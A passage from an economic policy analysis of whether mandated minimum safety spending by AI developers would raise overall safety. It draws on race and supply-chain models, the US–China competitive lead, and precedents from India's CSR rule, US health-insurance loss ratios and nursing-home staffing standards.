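The prediction also depends on assuming that the loser gets nothing. A developer that comes second may still have a valuable business, which a catastrophe would destroy. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that when one of N similar competing labs slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps without it. This always holds with two labs, but with three the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

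When one lab holds back, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But if each rival started with a low chance of winning, this also moves its odds closer to even, where extra speed improves them more. The second effect is larger when there are many labs and the prize is modest.

The same condition applies to the simple contest, and the reversal can be tiny. Suppose three developers compete for a prize of 1, each has a business worth 1, and a disaster at any of them destroys everything. Each puts 0.857 into safety. If a rule forces one up to 0.95, the other two each drop to 0.854. Their combined cut is less than a tenth of the forced increase, so the total still rises.

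Finally, safety may help a developer win. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other firms, which bear some of the costs when the AI is unsafe. The company can charge more for a safer model, and competition among its customers generally leads it to invest more in safety. The more customers will pay for safety, the weaker the race to the bottom, and the less likely a modest minimum is to bind.

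### When does enforcing safety help?

Han and colleagues have studied races with evolutionary models, in which companies copy successful strategies instead of working out a best response. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) summarises the results, reporting that companies in these models often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason not to. Han and colleagues (2021) compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Jensen and colleagues report that both reduce risk under some conditions, but that only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. A mandated minimum is closer to a tax, since it penalises companies that don't comply and pays nothing to those that do.

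The payoffs of a related game show how enforcement can go too far. In each round of the game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies each choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins a large prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what companies earn if they make the same choice in every round. A company that always chooses Unsafe loses everything with probability p.

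| Choices | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 68 × (1 − p) each |
| One Unsafe, one Safe | 121.6 × (1 − p) for Unsafe, 5.4 for Safe |

If p is below about 13%, both companies choose Unsafe and earn more than the 59 they would earn if both were safe, so forcing them to be safe makes them worse off. Between about 13% and 51.5%, they still both choose Unsafe but would earn more if both were safe, so enforcement helps them. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, there are two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both are unsafe. A temporary rule might then be enough, because once both are safe, neither gains by switching. Above 92.1%, both choose Safe without a rule.

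These payoffs cover only the companies, so if a failure also harms the public, enforcement is worthwhile at risks well below 13%. The experiment's main result is that players took more risks when they fell behind. A minimum would therefore most often constrain developers that are behind.

### Can more safety lead to more speed?

So far, developers have divided a fixed amount of effort. Jensen and colleagues let them decide how much compute to buy as well as how to split it. Safety grows with the compute that a developer puts into it, but more capable models are harder to make safe. They describe this with three numbers: α is how strongly safety responds to safety compute, β is how strongly capability responds to capability compute, and θ is how fast safety gets harder as capability rises. If both kinds of compute change by a factor c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by

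c^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. If a rise in the price of compute leads developers to halve both kinds of effort, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%, even though total safety effort has halved. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds fall by 16%. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this by computer for many values but did not prove it. Because nobody knows the true value of θ, total safety effort is an uncertain guide to safety.

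Lower safety costs can also speed up a race. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an online explanation of a similar model, shows developers using part of what they save on safety to improve performance. If a developer put all its savings into safety, its rival would also benefit from the lower risk and could overtake it.

Gan tests a policy very close to a required minimum. Three racing labs start with 5% of their compute in safety and 50% in capability research, and Gan then imposes higher safety shares on all three. The last column shows the risk if a common rule also set their capability research share at the level best for the labs as a group.

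| Required safety share | Research share the labs choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a rule also sets research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster. Gan's results for other rates of safety progress imply that a 25% minimum would have cut the risk to about 46% if the labs had kept research at 50%. Their extra speed therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

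The size of this reaction is doubtful. The labs put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into research, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because Gan omits customer revenue from their payoffs, whereas real companies need that revenue to pay for the next model. The risk figures also start from an assumed baseline of 75%. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it is a reason to doubt that a fivefold rise in safety effort would bring anything like a fivefold gain in safety.

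In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms develop AI while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. Racing at full speed is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. Faster safety progress makes keeping pace easier to sustain, because firms that do so can then develop AI faster without danger.

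For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race, and the chance of disaster is the same no matter how far development gets ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, both firms earn more by pacing than by racing once the disaster rate exceeds 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of that speed, the cut-off is 2% a year. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

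The two papers differ partly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and can respond at any time. If developers can see and respond to each other's moves, required spending on shared research might help them slow down together. But both Fudenberg and Koh's model and the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) take the rate of safety progress as given, so neither can predict how much developers would spend on safety under a rule.

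### How a share rule raises the price of speed

A minimum share also makes capability research more expensive. If at least a third of the research budget must go to safety, every dollar of capability research requires 50 cents of safety research. For a required share m, the requirement is m / (1 − m) dollars, which is 11 cents at a minimum of 10%, 33 cents at 25% and a dollar at 50%.

Suppose a developer spends 90 on capability and 10 on safety when a law sets the minimum at a third.

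| Response | Capability | Safety | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Keeps capability spending | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Cuts capability spending to 70 | 70 | 35 | 105 |
| Keeps its total budget | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Cuts capability spending to 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Safety spending falls below the original 10 only if capability spending drops by more than 78%. That would be a huge reaction to a price rise of at most 50%, and the true rise is smaller because the developer wanted some of the safety work anyway. The developer could more easily get around the rule by relabelling 23 of its 90 in capability spending as safety, which would bring the safety share to a third without changing its work.

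A fixed minimum does not raise the price of capability research. A developer that must spend 33 on safety can spend another dollar on capability research without spending more on safety. If the requirement is a share of all compute, as ptd proposes, a developer must do more safety work when it uses more compute for capability research or for serving customers.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 360, choose their own budgets, and spend on safety only when a rule requires it. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability spending. With no rule, each spends 90 on capability. If every dollar of capability also requires 50 cents of safety, each spends 60 on capability and 30 on safety, still 90 in total. Neither falls behind, because both face the same price, and all the safety money comes from what they would have spent on capability.

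### Bigger budgets and entrenched leaders

Real developers might instead raise their budgets to keep pace, as in the row where the total reaches 135. They might do this if investors believe that the prize is worth much more than companies now spend on it, or that any company that cuts back will lose the race. Total safety effort rises most in this case, but the rule would not slow the race.

Some companies could not raise the money. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. That risk is clearest when the minimum is a fixed amount. In the first section's example, a minimum of 5 is half of A's research budget of 10 but only 1.25% of C's budget of 400. Setting the minimum as a share of the budget treats them more evenly, though the cost of records and audits would still take a larger share of A's budget.

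If A gives up, the effect on total safety effort depends on whether the remaining developers take over its staff and chips. In the contest above, each of n equal developers puts n / (2n − 1) of its effort into safety, which is 0.60 with three developers and 0.667 with two. When one of three leaves, the other two each put a larger share into safety, but the total falls from 1.8 to 1.33. If they take over its resources, the total rises to 2.

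Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that consolidation can help. In their model, as in the contest, having more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether that makes a disaster more or less likely depends on the number of firms.

A leader with a secure position has less reason to cut corners but may also have less reason to please its customers, according to earlier economic work cited by Askell and colleagues. In Jensen and colleagues' model of two developers, a small discount on compute for one of them often makes a disaster more likely. A disaster becomes very unlikely only when the discount is so large that the other developer can barely compete. A spending minimum that weakened smaller developers without removing them could therefore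 make the race more dangerous. Exempting them would avoid that risk but leave them free to spend as little on safety as they liked.

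## Can a minimum on some companies lower safety elsewhere?

Companies that a minimum doesn't cover may still react to it, because some compete with the companies it covers and others buy from them. A hospital software firm, for instance, might rent a general-purpose model from a large developer and adapt it to answer patients' questions. Both companies can make the product safer, so each may leave some of the work to the other.

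### A model maker and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety rule for one of two companies developing an AI product together can make the finished product less safe. In their model, one company builds a general AI model to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, either raising its safety or leaving it unchanged, and the two share the revenue. The rule sets a minimum level of safety rather than of spending, and the companies are partners in a supply chain, not rivals.

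In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety. Let g be the level that the model maker reaches and f the final level. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Their payoffs are

2f − g² for the model maker, and

2f − (f − g)² for the specialist.

With no rule, each company earns 2 from an extra unit of safety, whoever adds it. Each company adds safety until the next bit costs as much as it earns, which happens at 1 unit. Final safety is therefore 2, and each company's payoff is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

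Suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.6. If the model maker still adds 1, the specialist also adds 1, as before, and the model maker gets 3. If the model maker adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.6 itself, at a cost of 2.56. It will do so, because its payoff of 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64 is still better than leaving the market. The model maker then gets 3.2, so it chooses to add nothing, and final safety drops from 2 to 1.6. Without the law, the model maker would get only 2 by adding nothing, because the specialist would add only 1.

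With a minimum of m, a model maker that adds nothing gets 2m, which is more than 3 if m is above 1.5. The law therefore lowers safety when the minimum is between 1.5 and 2. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type, with squared costs and shared revenue, there is a range of minimums just below the unregulated level that lower safety.

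| Rule | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Total spending | Payoffs (model maker, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Specialist's product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 3.2 and 0.64 |
| Specialist's product must reach 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 5.07 | 4.93 and 0 |
| Model maker must reach 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.56 | 2.64 and 4.2 |
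| Model maker must reach 2, final product 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 |

In the case where the minimum backfires, total safety spending still rises from 2 to 2.56, because one company does the work that two had done for less. A government that looked only at total spending would think its rule had worked.

A spending minimum wouldn't lower safety in this game. If the specialist had to spend 2.56, it would add 1.6 to whatever it received. The model maker would still earn 2 from each unit of its own work, so it would add 1, and final safety would be 2.6. A fixed target for the specialist does harm because the model maker can then leave the specialist to make up any shortfall.

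In the last row of the table, however, suitable minimums on both companies double safety, and both earn more than they did with no rule. They couldn't achieve this through promises alone, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets only half of the revenue. Once the model maker had added 2, the specialist would earn more by adding 1 than by adding the 2 it had promised. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

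Some examples also include a second attribute, performance. In one with three specialists, a minimum of 1.2 for the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the model maker prevented this.

### How likely is the backfire?

The range of 1.5 to 2 assumes that the companies always split revenue equally. The range is wider if the model maker gets a larger share. It runs from 1.75 to 2 if the model maker gets a quarter of the revenue, and from about 1.26 to 2 if the model maker gets three quarters.

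Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the revenue split once they know the rule, which can make the damage very small. In their main example, which uses smaller units, the rule lowers final safety from 0.50 to 0.49 and the model maker's contribution from 0.25 to 0.245. In the example above, two companies maximising their combined payoff would give the model maker just under 40% of the revenue. The model maker would then prefer to keep investing, so the minimum of 1.6 would do no harm.

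The specialist also can't switch suppliers in this model. A real company whose payoff fell from 3 to 0.64 might rent a safer AI model from another developer, and a model maker that feared this would have a reason to keep investing in safety. The backfire is most plausible where one supplier dominates and its customers can't easily switch.

### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that a minimum does not lower safety elsewhere. In its model, competing firms rent AI from one provider and bear the cost of mistakes, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. The provider first does some safety training, which helps every firm. Each firm then negotiates a fee to use the AI and afterwards adds safety training of its own, which helps only that firm.

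Each firm that buys from the provider wants a certain level of safety and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Suppose that level is 10 and the provider supplies 4, so each firm adds 6. If a law makes the provider supply 7, each firm adds only 3, and the product is as safe as before. The law makes the product safer only if it requires more than 10. This is complete crowding out between a supplier and its customers rather than between rivals.

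Total safety effort can even fall. The provider gets only part of what its work saves its customers, so it tends to invest less than would be best for the industry. If it charges a flat fee and can bargain for half of the savings, it stops spending when its last dollar of safety work saves its customers two dollars in total. A law that forces it to spend slightly more then lets its customers cut their own safety spending by about twice the increase. The industry spends less on safety in total, and the products are just as safe.

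A minimum on the firms' finished products doesn't reduce the provider's investment either, and may increase it. The paper says this differs from Laufer and colleagues' result partly because they do not directly model bargaining, but their game does include it. The order of events seems a better explanation. In the paper's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it can charge more if it has saved its customers work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the split beforehand, so the model maker gets no reward for reducing the specialist's costs.

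Competition among the customers has a mixed effect on how much the provider invests in safety. More customers make each piece of shared safety work more valuable, so the provider does more of it, and with enough customers it may do all of it. But if the customers sell very similar products, competition reduces the profits from which they pay the provider. The provider then invests less if it charges by usage. If it charges a flat fee, its investment may rise, fall or stay the same. Competition has a clearer effect on the customers themselves, who try to outdo each other on safety and generally invest more than would maximise their combined profits.

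A subsidy raises final safety only if it goes to the right company. While the firms are adding their own safety work, subsidising them makes the product safer, but subsidising the provider only changes who does the work. If the provider already does all the safety work, it should get the subsidy. Subsidies need public money, though the government could recover some of it by taxing the companies that benefit.

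Larger fines for accidents also increase safety work, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability encourages safety work if that work can prevent most accidents, but if many would happen anyway, the liability may shrink the business so much that companies invest less.

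### Which of these models fits a developer minimum?

The proposed spending minimums would apply to large developers, the model makers in both papers. The papers predict different effects. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist adds the same amount of safety, 1, whatever it receives, so extra safety work by the model maker makes the product safer by the full amount. In *Market Incentives*, customers cut their own safety work by as much as the model maker adds, until they have none left to cut.

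The second prediction seems more realistic for everyday faults. A hospital that already tests a chatbot for bad medical advice could test less if the developer tested more. But *Market Incentives* leaves out catastrophic risks. The hospital has no reason to check whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, so it probably has little testing of that kind to cut if the developer does more.

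### Developers outside the rule

A law that sets a minimum has to define which developers it covers. According to Laufer and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act distinguishes companies partly by how much computation they use, while California's unsuccessful Senate Bill 1047 also distinguished them by how much money they invested. Any cut-off gives companies a reason to stay below it. Suppose companies with research budgets of 100 or more must spend at least 25% on safety, and a smaller company voluntarily spends 5%. At a budget of 99 it spends about 5 on safety, but at 100 it must spend 25. It might keep its budget at 99, or move some of its research into a separate company.

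Business can also move from covered to uncovered developers. Suppose covered developers have combined research budgets of 400 and spend 5% on safety, while uncovered ones have 100 and spend 1%. Total safety effort is then 20 + 1 = 21. The next table shows how much of the covered developers' budgets would have to move to uncovered ones to cancel the gain from a minimum.

| Minimum for covered developers | Total safety effort if no business moves | Budget that must move to bring the total back to 21 |
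|---|---|---|
| 6% | 25 | 80, or 20% of the covered budgets |
| 10% | 41 | 222, or 56% |
| 25% | 101 | 333, or 83% |

As in the experiments, the gain from a low minimum is easier to cancel than the gain from a high one. A high minimum can still raise total safety effort even if the companies it covers lose a lot of business, but it also gives customers and investors more reason to leave those companies.

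Customers who leave covered developers would likely turn to open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. By July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to the newsletter AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, which attributes their popularity to price rather than ability. If covered developers raised their prices to pay for safety, more customers might switch to weaker models that the rule doesn't cover.

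In *Market Incentives*, simply having an open-weight alternative available lowers the provider's fee but doesn't change its safety investment. Customers who switch generally end up with less safety, because they lose the safety work the provider did for all its customers.

The amount of business that could move abroad is limited. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The six would have to triple their revenue to absorb a fifth of the two American companies' business.

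### Would American developers lose their lead?

The more common objection is that if American developers must divert resources to safety and Chinese ones don't, companies beyond the reach of American rules might develop the most capable AI. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

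A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk allows a rough estimate of how much a spending minimum would shorten that lead. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each halving of the American developers' compute would shorten their lead by a little over three months.

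The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives another estimate, equating ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. The table applies both estimates to Gan's assumed starting point, where a developer devotes half of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety.

| Change | Capability research | Delay, using the Institute's figures | Delay, using Astral Codex Ten's |
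|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rises to 25%, all taken from customers | stays at 50% | none | none |
| Safety rises to 25%, all taken from capability research | falls to 30% | 2.4 months | 2.7–5.3 months |
| Lifland and colleagues' plan | falls to 5% at most | at least 11 months | at least 12–24 months |

These delay estimates assume that progress depends only on compute and that an initial delay doesn't grow over time. If AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, a developer that falls slightly behind might keep losing ground, and the true delay would be longer than estimated.

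Astral Codex Ten's own conclusion is more reassuring, but it concerns testing and disclosure laws rather than spending minimums. It estimates that such laws might add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Requiring developers to spend a quarter or a third of their budget on safety would cost far more.

Estimates of the current lead vary too. ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, based mainly on Epoch AI's comparisons of publicly released models, but suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the lead has narrowed to two or three months. If that is right, even the 25% minimum could use up most or all of it.

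### Do followers slow down too?

These comparisons assume that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed. ChinaTalk argues that they wouldn't, because much of their progress depends on American progress. It calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist rides close behind the leader to save energy. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also copy techniques that others have proved to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training material for much less.

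The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months by which China's shortage of compute should set it back. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If so, a slowdown in America would also slow Chinese developers. If American developers kept each new model private for another six months while they tested it, Chinese developers would have to wait another six months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

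A minimum that funds longer testing before release would resemble this case. One that takes compute from capability research would resemble ChinaTalk's other scenario, which limits the resources developers can use. ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose a substantial part of their lead in that scenario, but probably not all of it. Lifland and colleagues' plan could cut capability research to a tenth of its former compute. If Chinese developers devoted half of their compute to such research, as American developers did before the cut, a sixteenfold American advantage in compute would still leave American developers with 1.6 times as much for capability research.

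ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is scarce. The Institute relied partly on distillation experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and other estimates vary widely. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of drafting is larger, because drafting includes more than distillation. Some Chinese developers would say the benefit is smaller. According to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

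American developers are also trying to stop distillation, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% drop in the data distillers collect. But the actions a model takes when it writes and tests code usually remain visible, so Chinese developers can still learn from them.

If these defences work, Chinese developers will fall further behind, so America can delay longer without losing its lead. But they will also depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay will shorten the lead by closer to a full month. Supporters of a minimum therefore can't assume both a 13-month lead and followers who slow down whenever the leaders do.

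Chip controls don't involve this trade-off, since a shortage of compute slows Chinese developers whatever American ones do. Compute rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rented compute. Lin reports that if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. In Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the estimated gap for open-weight models grows from between three and six months to about nine months.

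A larger lead may still not settle the political argument. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China comes more from perceptions of its strengths than from its measured capabilities. If lawmakers wait until the lead feels comfortable, they may never adopt a minimum.

Foreign developers might also change their safety spending. If a minimum required American companies to publish safety research, Chinese ones might cut their spending on similar work, or adopt methods they would never have paid to develop. In the second case, a rule covering only American companies would make foreign models safer without any increase in foreign spending.

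## What happened when firms in other industries were made to spend a minimum?

Governments have made companies in several other industries spend a minimum on something they would otherwise have spent less on. With accountants and lawyers, these companies could respond in ways that public goods games don't allow, such as paying more for the same work or reclassifying expenses.

### India's 2% rule

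Since April 2014, Indian companies above a certain size have had to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility, which covers causes such as education, health and poverty relief. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu (2022) report in *Regulation-induced CSR* that the authorities punished almost nobody, and that most Indian companies had spent nothing on these causes before the rule.

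*The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) compares what companies spent just before and just after the rule took effect. Most companies didn't have to disclose this spending before the rule, but India's securities regulator already required the 100 largest to do so. The paper has complete figures for 55 of these that made a profit in both years. The table uses the numbers from its 2016 version.

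| Companies, by spending in 2014 | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total spending, 2015 (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 companies below 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 10 companies at 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| All 55 | | | 30.6 | 35.6 |

The low spenders raised their spending by 60%, and the ten high spenders cut theirs by 21%. Total spending rose by 5 billion rupees, or 16%. It would have risen by 8.5 billion if the high spenders had kept spending as much as before, so their cuts offset about two fifths of the gain.

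As in the laboratory, ordinary variation could explain some of this. To check, Dharmapala and Khanna looked at companies that started between 1% and 2%. The typical company started at about 1%, so ordinary variation should have pulled this group down, but its spending rose by 0.4 percentage points of profit. That is good evidence that the rule raised spending by companies below 2%. It is weaker evidence about the ten above 2%, whose cuts could still be partly chance. Stronger evidence about them is that in 2015 companies from both groups were clustered at almost exactly 2%, which chance can't easily explain.

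Rajgopal and Tantri also found that companies which had spent voluntarily cut back once the rule covered them (*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, 2023). The 2022 version of their study reported a fall of 27.8%, according to Chhaochharia and colleagues, while Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) gives 33%.

The rule most likely raised total spending, though the Columbia summary also claims that the rule reduced it. A large cut by high spenders isn't enough to establish a reduction in the total. If the ten high spenders in the table had cut by 33%, the total would still have risen, to about 33.6 billion rupees, and they would have had to cut by more than half to cancel the increase. Chhaochharia and colleagues found that total reported spending in their much larger sample roughly tripled, rising by about 100 billion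 rupees. Some of that may be old spending that companies hadn't disclosed before, but the 55 companies in the table disclosed theirs in both years, and their total rose too.

### Why the high spenders cut back

The theory of public goods doesn't easily explain these cuts. A company that pays for one school has little reason to stop because another company has paid for a different one. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that companies had been giving to stand out. If a company gives 4% of its profit while others give nothing, people notice. Once everyone gives 2%, it might have to give 8% to look as generous as before, and it may decide this costs too much.

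Advertising figures fit this explanation. Rajgopal and Tantri found that former high spenders advertised more after the rule, presumably to regain some of the reputation they had lost. Dharmapala and Khanna found that fewer of all the companies covered by the rule advertised at all, perhaps because the required giving partly replaced advertising. A second explanation is that companies treated 2% as a target simply because the law named it, much as a norm seemed to form around the minimum in the experiments with low minimums.

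Either way, the Indian companies responded to the amount set by law, not to what others had provided. An AI developer that publishes safety research mainly to look more responsible than its rivals might do the same, even if its rivals' research is of no use to it.

### Did the Indian money do anything?

Reported spending can rise without anyone doing more. No outside auditor had to check what Indian companies reported under the rule, and managers could inflate the figures or route money back to themselves. Chhaochharia and colleagues therefore looked for results in schools, because education received 35% of the reported spending.

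The study compared districts in the same state at a similar level of development. Each extra million rupees (about $15,000) was associated with 138 more pupils enrolled for a year, six more teachers and four more toilets. In a second test, enrolment in districts where highly profitable companies had their headquarters rose relative to other districts only from 2015, when the money began to arrive. Almost all the gains were at private schools without state support, so government spending is unlikely to have caused them. The cost per extra pupil was less than half of what state governments typically spent per pupil, although adding a pupil to an existing school costs less than the average cost per pupil of running it.

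Share prices also suggest that the required spending was a real cost to companies. Dharmapala and Khanna found that when the government announced the plan in 2010, companies just above the profit level that would trigger the rule lost 2.6–3.3% of their value compared with companies just below it. That is at least as much as the 2% they would have to spend. Investors evidently expected the companies to spend the money and get almost nothing back.

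Some companies found ways around the rule. Gangopadhyay and Homroy found that companies clustered just below the profit threshold, and report that some manipulated their earnings to stay below it. Dharmapala and Khanna had seen no clear cluster in the rule's first year, so companies may have needed time to learn how to avoid it. Most companies that did spend the money chose a narrow set of similar projects, according to a study by Gatignon and Bode that Knowledge at Wharton describes. AI developers under a minimum might likewise all choose the safety work that is easiest to document, and total spending would then overstate how much distinct safety work they did.

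### When a share rewards higher costs

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, has required health insurers to spend on medical claims at least 80% of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers, and 85% of those from large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference. If it collects $100 from individual customers and pays out $79 in claims, it owes them $1.

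Lawmakers wanted this to bring premiums down, but insurers mostly raised the ratio by paying out more. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) used records for 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had been below the minimum ratio before the rule with insurers that had been above it. The next table shows how the first group changed relative to the second in the market for individual customers. Its figures come from the paper's 2018 draft, and the percentages are approximate.

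| Year | Share of premiums paid in claims | Claims per customer | Premiums per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | up 6.6 points | up 4.8% | down 3.6% |
| 2012 | up 8.2 points | up 9.5% | down 1.0% |
| 2013 | up 9.4 points | up 11.2% | down 0.8% |

None of the changes in premiums is statistically clear. However, when Cicala and colleagues accounted for how far below the required minimum each insurer had been, they found a clear fall in premiums in the first year, which then faded.

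This happened because an insurer below the minimum must refund any dollar it saves on claims, so it has no reason to bargain with hospitals or question a bill. An insurer at the minimum can even profit from higher costs. For example, an insurer with claims of 80 and premiums of 100 keeps 20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to 88 and customers will accept a premium of 110, it keeps 22.

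Cicala and colleagues think sicker new customers can't explain much of the rise in claims, although other parts of the health reform took effect at about the same time and might have brought such customers in. Even if enrolment at the low-ratio insurers had grown by 20%, which is near the largest increase consistent with their data, the newcomers would have had to cost 42% more than existing customers to account for the rise.

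Insurers already above the minimum hardly changed their ratios. Those that competed in the same state with insurers below it had ratios about 2.6 points higher than similar insurers elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. There is no sign that they cut back as firms in India did. Paying claims doesn't earn an insurer a reputation for generosity, so it may have had no advantage to lose when its rivals had to pay more. Non-profit insurers also covered most of the customers in this group, and they may have cared less about the extra profit from cutting back.

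Nobody knows how much patients gained. The American Economic Association quotes Marone as saying that some of the money probably reduced customers' out-of-pocket costs. The rest may have gone to doctors and hospitals as higher prices.

A developer that had to spend 25% of its research budget on safety would have a similar reason not to economise. It could meet the minimum by paying its safety researchers more or by running the same tests on more expensive chips. Even if every developer acted in good faith, a rule that made them all hire safety researchers at once would raise salaries if few were available, and total safety spending would grow faster than the amount of safety work. A minimum set in hours of chip time would avoid the salary problem, but it would give developers no reason to make their experiments efficient.

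The insurance rule also shows how much enforcement matters. Before 2011, 29 states had minimum ratios of their own. In states where the minimum for individual customers was 75% or more, over 40% of customers in 2010 had plans that missed it. State officials had mostly relied on insurers' forecasts when approving premiums, and did little if the results turned out differently. The federal rule uses actual results and automatically penalizes insurers by the amount of the shortfall. In 2019, India similarly began requiring companies to pay any shortfall in their required spending into a government fund. A safety minimum could copy this by making a developer that falls short pay the difference to outside researchers.

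### What nursing homes cut

Many American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) followed individual homes in California and Ohio as those states changed their rules. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average.

Homes paid for part of this by saving elsewhere. The rules counted an hour from a nurse aide the same as an hour from a professional nurse, so homes relied more on aides, who cost less. The rules also ignored staff who don't care for residents directly, and homes employed fewer of them. Still, Chen and Grabowski found that inspectors reported fewer severe failings and that some conditions that need intensive nursing improved, so residents seem to have gained on balance.

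A minimum for AI safety spending would have the same weakness if it treated every dollar or chip-hour alike. A developer could hire junior staff to run routine tests instead of experienced researchers to look for new dangers. It could also cut protective work that didn't count toward the minimum. For example, if security against model theft didn't count, the developer might cut its security budget to fund a new safety team.

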